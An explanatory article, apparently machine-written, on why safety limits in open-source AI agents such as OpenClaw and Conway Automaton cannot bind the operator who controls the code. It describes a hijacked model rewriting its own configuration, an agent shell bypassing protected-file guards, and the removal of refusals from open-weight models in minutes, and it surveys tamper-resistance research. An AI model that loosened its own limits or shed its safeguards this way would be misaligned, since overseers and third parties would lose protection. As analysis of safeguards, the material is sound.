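# Open-source AI agents and safety limits that their operators can edit

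## What an open-source agent is made of, and who can change each part

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act through tools. The model only produces text, but when that text includes a request to read a file, run a command or send a message, the program carries it out. An agent is open-source if its code is published under a licence that lets anyone run, change and share it. Such agents usually come with built-in limits on their behaviour, written into their code, configuration or instruction files. A typical limit makes the agent ask before it deletes anything. Whoever installs the agent has these files on their own computer and can edit them. How effective a limit remains after that depends a good deal on which part of the system it is in.

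OpenClaw is the best-known agent of this kind. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software engineer, released it in November 2025. According to TechTarget's *OpenClaw and Moltbook explained*, he built the prototype in an hour, and it did little more than connect WhatsApp to Claude, Anthropic's language model. By early February 2026 the project had over 200,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The non-profit OpenClaw Foundation now develops it, according to the project's code repository. The code is under the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice in copies. The chipmaker NVIDIA, in *How Do I Make Sure My Claw or Long‑Running Agent Is Secure* (2026), cites as an advantage that the person running the code can inspect and modify every layer.

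### One request, followed through

Suppose someone who runs OpenClaw at home sends it the WhatsApp message "clear my inbox". The message arrives at the Gateway, a process that runs all the time on that person's machine. The Gateway holds the connections to chat services, the configuration and the credentials (the passwords, tokens and keys that let the agent act in its owner's name). It first checks the sender. On most chat channels, a stranger who writes to the agent receives only a pairing code, according to OpenClaw's *Security*.

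After accepting the owner's message, the program builds a prompt, the text that the model will read. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists its parts: a base prompt that ships with the software, descriptions of the agent's skills (instruction files that teach it particular jobs), some context files, and any settings for this one run. The base prompt has a short safety section that reminds the model to avoid seeking power or getting around oversight. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, the owner can edit the context files, which include AGENTS.md, for operating instructions, and SOUL.md, for "Persona, boundaries, tone". If the owner wants the agent to ask before deleting mail, the easiest way is to add that instruction to AGENTS.md. But by default the program shortens any context file above 12,000 characters, so the model may not see the instruction unless it opens the file itself.

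The program then sends the prompt to the model set in the configuration. In most installations this is a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) points out in *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) that the owner's messages, and the files and emails the agent can open, may be sent to that provider as context, perhaps without the owner realising.

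The model can't access the mailbox directly, so it sends back a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a command that lists unread messages. The program checks that the arguments have the right form, and a plugin can block the call at this point. If the owner has switched on command approvals, the program compares the command with a list of permitted ones and may prompt the owner for approval. By default, no prompt appears and the command runs directly on the machine with all the permissions of the user account that installed OpenClaw, so the agent can open any file the owner can.

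The program adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The model might then generate a request to archive forty newsletters and delete the rest. This cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer, which the Gateway delivers over WhatsApp. Each attempt with a given model has a default time limit of 48 hours. The deletion happens on the mail company's servers, which receive a request with valid credentials and carry it out.

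The harness is all the code around the model, which builds prompts, runs tools, keeps memory and asks for permission. In an open-source agent, the harness is the part that is open source.

### Who is involved

The operator is the person or organisation that installs and runs the agent and controls its machine. Becoming an operator takes little equipment or technical skill. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* requires the free runtime Node.js, a key for Anthropic's models, a phone with WhatsApp, a machine that stays on (an old desktop will do) and some comfort with editing text files.

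The developer writes and publishes the agent software. OpenClaw's developers are the Foundation and its contributors. Anyone who publishes a fork (a separately maintained copy that may differ from the original) is also a developer. The model provider runs the model on its servers and rents out access. Third parties are people the agent affects who neither run it nor wrote it. In the inbox example, they are the people who sent the mail and anyone who receives a reply the agent wrote.

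One person can fill several of these roles. An operator who changes the harness becomes the developer of that copy, at least in practice, and an operator who runs a model at home has no model provider.

### Open code is separate from open weights

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Whether the harness is open is separate from whether the weights are open, but people often confuse the two because both are called "open".

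OpenClaw with Claude is an open harness around closed weights. Its operator can rewrite every instruction sent to the model and every rule for handling its answers, but cannot retrain Claude or switch off the checks Anthropic runs on its servers. If OpenClaw runs a downloaded model instead, the operator can change both the harness and the weights. NVIDIA recommends running models locally for privacy, because sensitive data then stays in the operator's own environment, but this also means that no provider can monitor or refuse requests. A closed commercial application can also contain an open-weight model, in which case users could retrain the weights but could not read the harness.

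An agent can also use an open-weight model that runs on somebody else's servers. One example setting in OpenClaw's documentation connects the agent to Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, through the routing service OpenRouter. The operator of such an agent depends on a provider but could download the model instead.

### Where a limit can sit

Take the rule that the agent must not delete mail without asking. It could sit in any of seven places.

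| Place | What the rule looks like there | Who can remove it | Access they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | A sentence in AGENTS.md | The operator; also the agent, if it can write to its own workspace | A text editor |
| Configuration | An approval prompt for any command off the permitted list | The operator | Write access to the settings, or one command |
| Harness code | A check in the program that holds back every deletion until the operator confirms it | The operator, for their own copy; the developer, for everyone who installs the next version | The source code and the tools to rebuild it |
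| Operating-system sandbox | A closed-off environment from which the agent's commands cannot reach the mail account | The operator, or whoever administers the machine | Administrative control of the machine or its sandbox software |
| Model weights | Training that makes the model inclined to ask before it destroys anything | The provider, for a hosted model; the operator, for an open-weight one | A copy of the weights and hardware to retrain them |
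| Provider's servers | A filter that refuses certain requests, or a rule that suspends the account | The provider | Control of the servers |
| The service acted on | A mail credential that permits reading and not deleting | The mail company; also the operator, where the account settings let them issue a broader credential | Control of the service, or a login to the account |

Instruction files, configuration, harness code and the sandbox are all on the operator's machine, but some are harder to change than others. For instance, OpenClaw's sandbox has a list of credential folders and system paths that it will not expose to the agent. According to OpenClaw's account of its trust boundary, no setting turns that list off. An operator can still delete the list by editing the source code, and the repository's instructions for building from source consist of five short commands.

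Plugins fall between changing a setting and rewriting the code. OpenClaw lets them attach to the agent loop at fixed points, where they can redirect a request to a different model or add text to the prompt. A script can also replace SOUL.md with another persona as the program assembles the prompt, and neither method requires changing the published code.

The operator cannot change the model provider's servers or the mail company's, but can still avoid some of the limits they enforce. An operator who dislikes a provider's filter can switch providers by changing the model's name, which is one line in the configuration. The narrow mail credential restricts only an operator who cannot obtain a broader one or chooses not to. Many outside services similarly enforce limits that the account holder sets. For example, IMDA suggests using the messaging platform's own permissions to restrict who may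 post in shared chat channels, because OpenClaw may otherwise accept instructions from any participant.

### OpenClaw's own account of whom it trusts

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one trust boundary for each Gateway, which can cover a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. Anyone who can modify the Gateway's files and configuration counts as a trusted operator. The document recommends that people who do not trust each other run separate Gateways, ideally on separate machines, because everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the agent's powers.

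Command approvals are, in the developers' words, "guardrails for operator intent". They help keep the agent to the commands its operator wants it to run. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an approval on a paired device covers one exact command in one working folder. If the command runs a script, the harness tries to tie the approval to that file, so that it can refuse to run the command if the file changes after approval. If approvals are on and nobody is available to respond to a request, the harness denies it by default.

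The same page gives a one-line command that sets the whole policy to maximum permission without prompts, a preset the developers named "yolo". To apply the preset, an operator stops the Gateway, runs the command, and starts the Gateway again.

A new installation starts out close to that state. For commands on the host machine, the default security level is "full" and the default for asking is "off", which the trust model describes as intentional and not a vulnerability by itself. Sandboxing is also off by default, according to OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing*. When it is on, the standard container has no network access, a read-only system and an unprivileged user. The Gateway still runs outside the sandbox, and OpenClaw's guide to sandboxing says the result is "not a perfect security boundary".

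OpenClaw's developers call these defaults conservative, while IMDA calls the configuration permissive. Both descriptions are fair because they concern different kinds of access. A new OpenClaw is fairly closed to outsiders. On a regular installation, it accepts connections only from its own machine, sends strangers a pairing code, and admits only group chats on a list. But it leaves the operator's own files and commands open to the agent, on the reasoning that the operator asked for an assistant and one that keeps asking for permission is not much help. Whoever packages the software can choose different defaults. The company Kilo has a product based on OpenClaw that uses the same approval system, but Kilo's *Exec Approvals* describes a default that denies every command on the host until the operator lists it.

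OpenClaw's *System prompt* calls the safety wording in the prompt advisory, meaning that it guides the model but enforces nothing. For enforcement, the developers point to tool policy, approvals, sandboxing and lists of permitted senders, which they say operators can disable "by design". IMDA, considering prompts from the user's side, similarly warns that a model may bypass or "forget" an instruction to seek approval. Bau Lab, an AI research group at Northeastern University, notes in *OpenClaw AI Agents* that instruction files are plain text and that the agent can read, edit and extend any of them. The researchers mention this as a convenience, but it is also a weakness, because the agent can change instructions in AGENTS.md that are meant to restrain it.

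The developers do try to stop the model from loosening its own settings. The agent has a tool for changing the Gateway's configuration, and a guard on that tool is meant to keep the model away from sensitive options. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the guard relied on a manually maintained list of forbidden settings, which fell behind as the software gained new ones. As a result, a model hijacked by a malicious message could have changed how commands run or where credentials go, and the change would have survived a restart. In version 2026.4.23, the developers replaced the list with a short one of harmless settings that the model may change, and the guard now blocks changes to all others. The advisory rates the flaw as high in severity because OpenClaw's security model does not treat the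 model as a trusted party. Under that security model, it is not a flaw that the operator can change the same settings in a text editor.

The guard covers only one tool, so a model with an unrestricted shell under the operator's account could presumably reach the same settings another way. That is a good reason to follow IMDA's advice and put kill switches, outbound traffic rules and logging in a separate system that the agent cannot modify, though the operator would still control that system.

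### When the operator is the one who removes the limit

All of these defences treat the operator as trusted. They guard against strangers who message the agent, web pages and emails with hidden instructions, and a model that errs or has been manipulated. OpenClaw's developers give priority first to deciding who can talk to the agent, then to deciding where it can act, and then to limiting the damage from a model they assume can be fooled. Outside reviewers have considered much the same threats. The *OpenClaw Threat Model* from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for computer security, includes an attacker who wears down the agent's safeguards over many messages and the exposure of the operator's keys to model providers. NVIDIA's hardened version of OpenClaw, NemoClaw, adds an outer barrier that intercepts connections to unlisted hosts, but the operator again approves any exceptions,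 according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026).

For most personal assistant tasks, operators should be able to edit the safety limits. If an agent asks for confirmation before deleting email, the check protects the operator, who owns the mailbox. An operator who finds it tiresome and turns it off accepts a risk to their own mail.

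Some limits, however, protect other people. A harness might cap the number of messages an agent sends to strangers in an hour, make it disclose that it is an AI, or refuse to let it probe computers that belong to somebody else. The operator may have a reason to remove such a limit, and open distribution makes it possible for every operator to do so. OpenClaw's trust model openly leaves this case out, so a bug report saying that the operator can disable approvals would describe the software working as documented. An operator might remove a message cap only because it interferes with a newsletter, but the recipients are no better protected than if the reason had been spam. A limit in the code does little to restrain the person who controls that code. This follows from how computers work, and better programming by the developers would not change it.

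Operators can also change the limits in a closed program if it runs on their own machine. Without the source, they can still patch the compiled file, alter the program's memory while it runs, or place a proxy between it and the network. This takes more skill than changing an open harness, and an update may undo the work. With an open harness, the operator only has to find and edit a readable line and rebuild, and once someone publishes a fork with the change, others can use it without doing even that. The extra effort is a real obstacle for casual users but a small one for determined people. It is also not always necessary. Claude Code, Anthropic's proprietary coding agent, has a permission mode called "bypassPermissions", which the operator can request when starting the program.

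## Why code cannot bind the person who controls it

A developer who writes a safety limit into an agent, such as a check that stops it from deleting mail without asking, can honestly promise that the limit will work if the published code runs unmodified. Developers spend most of their effort writing, testing and debugging the check. But the operator decides which code runs on the machine, so the promise depends on a condition that the operator controls.

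Some notation makes the problem easier to see. Call the published program P, the program that actually runs on the operator's machine R, and the unwanted act X. The developer promises:

*If R = P, then R never does X.*

A stranger who might receive the agent's messages would want a stronger promise:

*For every program R that the operator could run, R never does X.*

The operator could delete the check from P and run the resulting program, which can do X, so the stronger promise is false. Adding more checks to P doesn't help, because the operator can delete those too. A developer might write the code so that deleting the check breaks the agent, but the operator could then repair the agent or switch to another one. Any program the operator could run that does X makes the stronger promise false, even if it doesn't resemble P.

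The developer's promise covers only the unmodified code, so it stays technically true whatever the operator does. If an operator removes a cap on messages and the agent sends ten thousand of them, the developer has broken no promise, but the promise has not protected the people who received the messages. Testing is limited in the same way, because a developer who runs P a million times without seeing X has good evidence that running P does not lead to X, but no evidence about how many machines are running P.

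"Unmodified" also has to cover more than the source code. An operator can leave the harness's code unchanged and write a small script that answers "yes" to each approval prompt, or reset the machine's clock so that a limit of fifty messages an hour starts again every few minutes. The full condition is therefore closer to "the published code runs unmodified, with its published settings, on a machine that gives it correct information", and the operator controls whether each part of that condition holds.

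### What a binding check would need

Computer scientists worked out what makes a check binding long before language models existed. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel of specialists' conclusions on how to do this safely. The panel's main worry was a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes a program to access files they are not cleared to see, or who alters the operating system to switch off its controls.

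The panel's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor looks the attempt up in a list of what that user may do, and allows or refuses it. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that does this job:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked, with no route around it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

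Anderson showed how a real system failed the requirements that a security mechanism always be invoked, be small enough to test completely, and resist tampering. On one Honeywell computer of the time, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write data, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system counted as the mechanism, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely. It did not resist tampering either, since several teams had already broken in.

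Agent harnesses have similar faults. OpenClaw's command approvals, for instance, are off by default, so most commands run unchecked. Developers can fix such faults by sending every tool call through one short, thoroughly tested function that is on by default. The mechanism would then meet two of Anderson's requirements, but it would still not be tamper-proof, because the operator can edit the function. The operator can also undo the other two, by deleting the line that calls the function or by changing its code, since a proof that the published version is correct doesn't carry over to an edited copy.

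Anderson recognized this dependency, writing that the reference monitor requires physical protection of the computer, its storage and its terminals but does not provide it. He also assumed that an outside authority decides what each user may do. At an Air Force site, the Air Force wrote the rules and locked the computer room, while the user it worried about sat at a terminal. The operator of a home agent owns the computer and has the administrator's password. A rule meant to protect strangers must therefore restrain a person who has the powers that Anderson gave to the Air Force.

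Adding cryptography to an agent doesn't stop an operator who controls its code from changing its limits. The agent MUR Commander has a constitution, a file that lists what it may do, what needs human approval and what it must never do. Its developers call this file "tamper-proof" because the program checks it against a digital signature and a checksum. These checks protect the file from anyone who can change the file but not the program. But the developers have also published the source code of the module that handles the constitution. An operator who builds the program from source can remove the signature check, or substitute their own key and sign any constitution they like.

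### Whether hiding the code would help

A check is harder to delete if you can't find it. Software obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is difficult to understand, and developers of closed software sometimes use it to protect their work. Cryptographers have studied how well obfuscation can possibly work, and their results are partly negative.

The strongest goal cryptographers have set for obfuscation is called a virtual black box. A person who holds the obfuscated program should learn nothing from it beyond what they could learn by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. *On Quantum Obfuscation* (2016) states the condition more exactly: for any efficient algorithm that has the obfuscated code, there must be another efficient algorithm that does as well with access only to inputs and outputs.

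In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can turn every program into a black box, whose code reveals nothing more than running it would. A simplified version of their argument uses two small programs and two long secret numbers, *a* and *b*. Program C returns *b* if its input is *a*, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes a whole program as its input, runs it on *a*, and returns 1 if the answer is *b*. Someone who can only send inputs to C and D would have to guess *a* to get anything but 0 out of C, so they cannot tell C apart from a program that always returns 0. Someone who has C's code, however scrambled, can tell at once by feeding it to D, which returns 1. If C and D are joined into a single program, no obfuscator can turn the result into a black box.

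This example is artificial, and cryptographers know how to hide some simpler programs in the black-box sense. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) mentions point functions, which respond to exactly one input, much as a password check does. But the impossibility also applies to programs that people use, such as pseudo-random functions, a basic component of modern cryptography. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues showed in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (2014) that black-box hiding fails for every family of these functions when the attacker has some side information related to the program, provided that a weaker kind of obfuscation exists. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) extended the negative result to programs encoded as quantum states.

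The weaker kind, indistinguishability obfuscation, concerns two programs of the same size that give the same output for every input. If someone obfuscates one of them, nobody should be able to work out efficiently which one it was. Barak's proof does not rule this out. According to the survey *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017), a crude method achieves it for every program by replacing the program with a table of all its inputs and outputs. Such a table would be far too large to be practical for most software, so researchers have looked for efficient methods.

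Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum proved that indistinguishability obfuscation is equivalent to what they called best-possible obfuscation, in which the obfuscated program leaks no more than any other program of similar size that does the same job. This restores some of what Barak and colleagues had ruled out, because a developer could know that no other obfuscator would hide more. But the developer would still not know how much is hidden. If every version of a program reveals some fact, the best-possible version may reveal it too.

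These definitions are also all about what someone can learn from a program, but an operator who wants to remove a limit mostly needs to change what the program does. Suppose an agent deletes mail only after someone types a password that the operator doesn't know. Cryptographers could hide the password, but the operator could still replace the password check with code that always approves, or connect the same model and mailbox to a different harness. Hiding code protects a limit only if the hidden part contains something that the agent needs and the operator can't get elsewhere, such as a decryption key. In the inbox example, the agent needs the mail credential, which the operator supplied.

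Obfuscation cannot hide the safety limits in most open-source agents, because the developers have published the readable source. An obfuscated copy would slow down only people who had not looked at the repository. A developer could keep one component closed and obfuscate it, but the agent would then be only partly open source, and the operator could still remove the component unless the rest of the agent depended on it.

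### How sharing lowers the cost of an edit

An imperfect obstacle can still be useful. *Protection of Information*, a set of study notes on computer security, lists "work factor" among the field's design principles, meaning that a protection only has to take more effort to break than intruders are willing to put in. This works well for safes because each burglar has to drill their own hole, but with software one person can do the work and give everyone else the result.

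Here is an invented example. Suppose the first person to remove a limit spends C hours on it and publishes a fork. N people then use the fork, and each spends d hours finding and installing it. The average cost per person is

C/N + d.

If C is 40 hours, N is 1,000 people and d is 0.1 hours (six minutes), the time per person is 40/1,000 + 0.1 = 0.14 hours, or a little over eight minutes. If the developer makes the limit take twice as long to remove, the time per person rises only to 0.18 hours, or about eleven minutes.

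| Invented case | C (hours) | N (people) | d (hours) | Cost per person (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Removal takes twice as long | 80 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Installing the fork takes an hour | 40 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.04 |
| Nobody shares the result | 40 | 1 | 0.1 | 40.1 |

With this many users, the time it takes to find and install the fork matters far more than the time it took to remove the limit. To bring the average up to ten hours by making removal harder, the developer would have to raise C to 9,900 hours. Making forks inconvenient would be more effective. If the main project releases updates often, for example, the fork's maintainer has to keep merging them, and users who fall behind miss security fixes. Users also have to decide whether to trust a stranger's copy of a program that will read their mail. These difficulties recur with every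 release, but they affect people who fork the agent for harmless reasons just as much.

The average doesn't show that one person has to spend the first 40 hours, and be willing to publish the result, before anyone else can use it. This helps the developer, because the limit stays if no one who wants it gone will put in that much work. It is unlikely to protect an open-source harness, though, because C is usually far less than 40 hours. If it takes half an hour to find the check, delete it and rebuild, the average time per person in the example is 0.1005 hours, almost all of which is spent installing the fork.

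### Conway Automaton

Conway Research's *Automaton*, a project from early 2026, shows how much can depend on whom a limit is meant to restrain. It is an agent designed to run continuously without a human operator. It pays for its own computing from a cryptocurrency wallet and stops if the balance reaches zero. It can edit its own source code while it runs and, if it earns enough, start a "child", a new agent with its own wallet.

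Conway Research gave the agent a constitution of three laws, with earlier laws overriding later ones. Under Law I, the agent must not harm people, which includes stealing, deceiving and breaking into other systems, and must not act when it is unsure whether an action would cause harm. Under Law II, it must earn its living by honest work and never by spam or scams. Law III requires it to be truthful about what it is and gives its creator full rights to audit it, but lets it guard its reasoning and prompt against strangers. The project's README (the introductory page of a code repository) describes the laws as "Immutable. Propagated to every child." Most of these rules protect third parties, so an operator might have a motive to remove them.

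This wording comes from the README in a fork kept by the GitHub user Rau1CS, but it agrees with accounts of the original repository. SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research*, a directory entry for the original, describes the core laws and protected files as immutable and lists the same MIT licence. COAI Research's *Position*, a critique that cites the original, describes the same three laws and adds that each child receives them.

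The laws bind the running agent as far as the protection works. According to the README, the agent can change most of its own code but not the protected files, which include the constitution. The program also logs every change and limits how often the agent can make one. COAI Research objects that the program's code enforces this protection, and the agent can modify the rest of that code. The agent also has a shell and can write files. If the protection covers only the agent's self-editing tool, the shell may let the agent bypass it, much as a shell might get around OpenClaw's configuration guard.

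COAI Research also argues that the laws could fail even if nobody edited the file, because an agent has to interpret words such as "harm" and "genuine value", and one that is running out of money has an incentive to interpret them loosely. The README describes an agent in the "critical" tier, the last before its balance reaches zero, as "Seeking any path to revenue." The worry is plausible, but COAI Research presents no test in which an automaton broke its laws, and it thinks that current versions probably can't do serious harm.

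A child agent gets the laws because its parent's code copies them. An operator can edit that code, and the parent may be able to as well, so the child's version is only as reliable as the code. The code also copies a constitution that someone has changed. If an operator deletes the ban on spam before starting the first agent, that agent's descendants inherit a constitution without the ban. COAI Research proposes that someone independent check each child before it starts work, because a faithful copy of the text doesn't guarantee that the child will follow it.

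The laws don't bind an operator who edits them before building the program. The README gives four commands for installing it: download the repository, enter its folder, install the dependencies and build. Between the download and the build, the laws are ordinary text on the operator's disk. No automaton is running yet to protect them, so the operator can change them in a text editor and delete the code that would protect them. The MIT licence permits this. The Rau1CS fork still has all three laws in its README, but the licence did not require its owner to keep them.

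"Immutable" fairly describes what Conway Research intends while its published program runs, but people can download the program and change it. Conway Research also runs a hosting service for these agents, and it could refuse to host an agent whose operator had changed the laws, if it had a way to tell. That limit would apply only on Conway's servers, and it would not depend on the word "immutable" in the README.

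### What built-in limits still stop

Developers of self-modifying agents could fairly reply that they were trying to prevent accidents, not restrain the operator. Evolver, a tool for such agents, stops them by default from overwriting its core code and reverses any change they do make to a protected file. Evolver's *Protected Files* warns that a bug in the code that checks proposed changes could lead it to approve dangerous ones, and that breaking the code that undoes bad changes could lose the user's data. A file check is a sensible way to prevent such a chain of accidents. Evolver's *Security Model* documents a setting that lets the agent modify the core code for certain repairs, and recommends it only for controlled experiments. The operator can turn this setting on with one line, but that is not a flaw in a safeguard against accidents.

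The same kind of limit can also hold against an agent that an attacker has manipulated. NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026) describes such limits in NemoClaw, its hardened version of OpenClaw. The configuration folder is read-only, and the software checks it against a stored fingerprint. The agent's file permissions are fixed when the sandbox is created, and the sandbox leaves out the tools the agent would need to build new software. NVIDIA claims that an agent cannot loosen its own policy even after reading a malicious instruction. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but the design is sound in principle because the controls are outside what the agent can write to. By Anderson's standard, the controls could be tamper-proof with respect to the agent, but not with respect to the operator, who creates the sandbox.

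*Ouroboros* (2026), which presents a coding agent that rewrites its own code, makes this difference in standing explicit. The agent has a constitution with a protected core of principles that it cannot delete or demote. One of these principles is that "operator shutdown, rollback, and replacement remain authoritative". The operator also has an emergency command that must stop every process at once, and no code, prompt or argument from the constitution may delay it. The designers had good reason to give the operator final authority. The control over the machine that lets an operator remove a safety limit also lets them stop a misbehaving agent, so a design that took this control away would create other dangers.

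Built-in limits probably also stop a good deal of casual misuse. Someone might type "message everyone in this directory" on an impulse and give up when the agent refuses, without thinking of rebuilding it. The benefit shrinks once a fork without the limit is easy to find. Its size also depends on how many operators leave the defaults alone, which has to be measured in the field.

Anderson wrote that the controls in the systems of his day existed "to contain accidents or errors". He meant it as a criticism, because the Air Force needed protection against malicious users. But someone whose personal assistant tidies their inbox mostly wants protection against accidents and errors. Anderson advised deciding first which threats a system has to withstand, and agent developers would do well to follow that advice in their documentation. People can test the claim "The running agent cannot change this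 file", whereas "tamper-proof" doesn't specify who might do the tampering, so readers could easily assume that the operator can't change the file either.

### Four ways to repair the guarantee

A limit in the code holds only if the operator leaves it in place, so protecting third parties from the operator requires something beyond the code. There are four broad options, each of which deals with that condition differently.

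One response is to make the limits harder to edit, so that more operators leave them in place. A developer can close part of the code or release updates that fork maintainers struggle to keep up with. Researchers have also tried to train open-weight models so that their safeguards resist later retraining. The cost example suggests that this approach works better against people acting alone than against a community that shares its results. Making editing harder also hinders operators who want to fix a bug or adapt the agent to their own needs.

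Another approach is to make editing visible, so that someone other than the operator can find out whether the agent has been changed. Signed builds show whether a release has changed since its developer issued it, and remote attestation lets another party check from a distance what a machine has loaded. The operator can still edit the agent, but can no longer pass the edited version off as the original. This protects third parties only if a verifier checks and acts on the result, for example by refusing a connection. A check that runs on the operator's machine and reports only to the operator adds little protection.

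The limit can also be enforced somewhere the operator doesn't control, so that editing the agent's code doesn't remove it. For example, a mail company that accepts only a hundred messages an hour from each account enforces that limit on every agent, edited or not. Under the definition in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a constitution for agents that run buildings must bind every agent admitted to the system, whoever built it, and must be enforced by machinery separate from the agents. Automaton's constitution does not meet that definition because its enforcement is part of the agent. The paper acknowledges that the outside machinery can also be wrong, in its case because the computer model of the building that does the checking may contain errors.

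An outside limit only covers what passes through the service that enforces it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for registering AI agents, faces this problem with agents that copy themselves. Participating businesses, such as banks and airlines, would refuse to deal with an unregistered copy, and the authorities could revoke the registration of the agent that made it. Registered agents would also refuse to pass on regulated transactions for an unregistered copy. The proposal acknowledges that it has no other way to control such copies. If a copy never needs a participating business, the refusals don't affect it. The scheme therefore depends on agents needing money, data and computing power, which they would mostly have to get from participants.

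The remaining option is to hold operators accountable. They can still edit the limits, but they risk losing an account, paying damages or being prosecuted for what follows. *AgentCity* (2026), which proposes a system of rules for large numbers of agents that trade with one another, takes this approach. It argues that people could govern anonymous agents by holding the human behind each one accountable, without having to make every agent virtuous. This is still a hypothesis, which a planned test with 50 to 1,000 agents might confirm. The approach also requires someone to trace the agent to a person, which will be difficult with an agent like Automaton that creates its own wallet and can start child agents that do the same. COAI Research asks who would be responsible if such an agent did harm, and notes that the creator has the right to audit it but no duty to step in.

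## How well safeguards last when the operator holds the model

Suppose an operator deletes every safety check from OpenClaw's harness, including the approval prompts and the safety section of the base prompt, then tells the agent to break into a neighbour's computer. A hosted model such as Claude may still refuse, because its provider trained it to decline such requests and editing the harness doesn't undo that training. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, the operator can remove the model's refusals too.

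People can sometimes get around a hosted model's refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a model into complying, and an operator who controls the harness controls the wording of every prompt. But the provider can respond by retraining the model or closing the account. Whoever releases an open-weight model cannot retrain or shut off the copies that others have already downloaded. Any lasting protection has to be in the weights because, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, access rules cannot apply to weights that anyone can download, and filters on inputs and outputs cannot constrain someone who runs the model directly.

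### How quickly refusals come off

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported on tests it had run with Alice, an AI security company, on open-weight models from Meta and Google. According to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times reprint of the article, the Financial Times used a free tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of ricin. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about dispersing chlorine gas in a crowded indoor space, generated code to steal credit card details, and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse.

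Google replied that this kind of removal is a known challenge for all open models and that it rigorously evaluates its own models before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said Meta does not release models that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk. GitHub, which hosts the tool, said it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows source code that could help someone develop malware, because such code has educational value. Alice did not notify the three companies before giving its findings to the newspaper.

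The article describes individual answers and gives no success rate. Alice's co-founder provides some figures in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), though these may come from a separate test. Alice altered six models and gave each one 110 dangerous prompts. The altered models complied with 96% to 100% of them. One model went from refusing every prompt to answering every prompt, so strong safety training did not seem to make removal harder. Some caution is warranted because Alice sells protection against threats like this. Its figures also measure whether a model complied, not whether its instructions would work.

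Most people who want such a model don't have to make one, because they can copy one that someone else has altered, as with a fork of a harness. The tool's author told the Financial Times that people had used it to produce more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. That averages about 3,700 downloads per model. These are the author's own figures, and a download is not the same as a user, but other evidence suggests a similar trend. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a reprint of an NPR report, reports over 6,000 models altered in this way on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compared with about 600 in 2024.

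### Training a model to refuse, and training it to forget

Refusals are so easy to remove because models learn them late in training. A model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, when developers train it on an enormous amount of text. They then train it to decline harmful requests, but the knowledge needed to answer those requests stays in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports an argument that this later training often acts as a "wrapper" over abilities the model still has.

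Researchers have tried to make a model's safeguards harder to undo. They usually test this by fine-tuning the model, which here means training it further on harmful examples. Each small adjustment of the weights is a step, so the number of steps roughly measures the attacker's effort. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed a method called TAR. It first scrambles the model's internal activity when the model processes hazardous text. It then simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the hazardous knowledge stays inaccessible afterwards. The researchers tested TAR against 28 attacks and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

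Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found the protection much weaker than first reported. They repeated three of the original attacks on the published eight-billion-parameter TAR model, five times each, changing only the randomness in the training. They then tested the model's knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, where guessing scores about 25%. The original paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before it had any safeguard. An attacker can try several times and keep the best result, so a defence that usually works is not enough.

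The safeguard also damaged the model. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 4.3% to 18.8% on one set of harmful requests unrelated to the safeguard's purpose. Qi and colleagues found that a second defence, RepNoise, was similarly fragile on a seven-billion-parameter model. At some attack settings, in the worst of five runs, the defended model became almost as harmful as an undefended model subjected to the same attack.

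They compare such methods to safes certified to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and ask researchers to make similarly narrow claims. They don't conclude that the methods are worthless. A safeguard that survives ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning would be useful even if a determined attacker could remove it.

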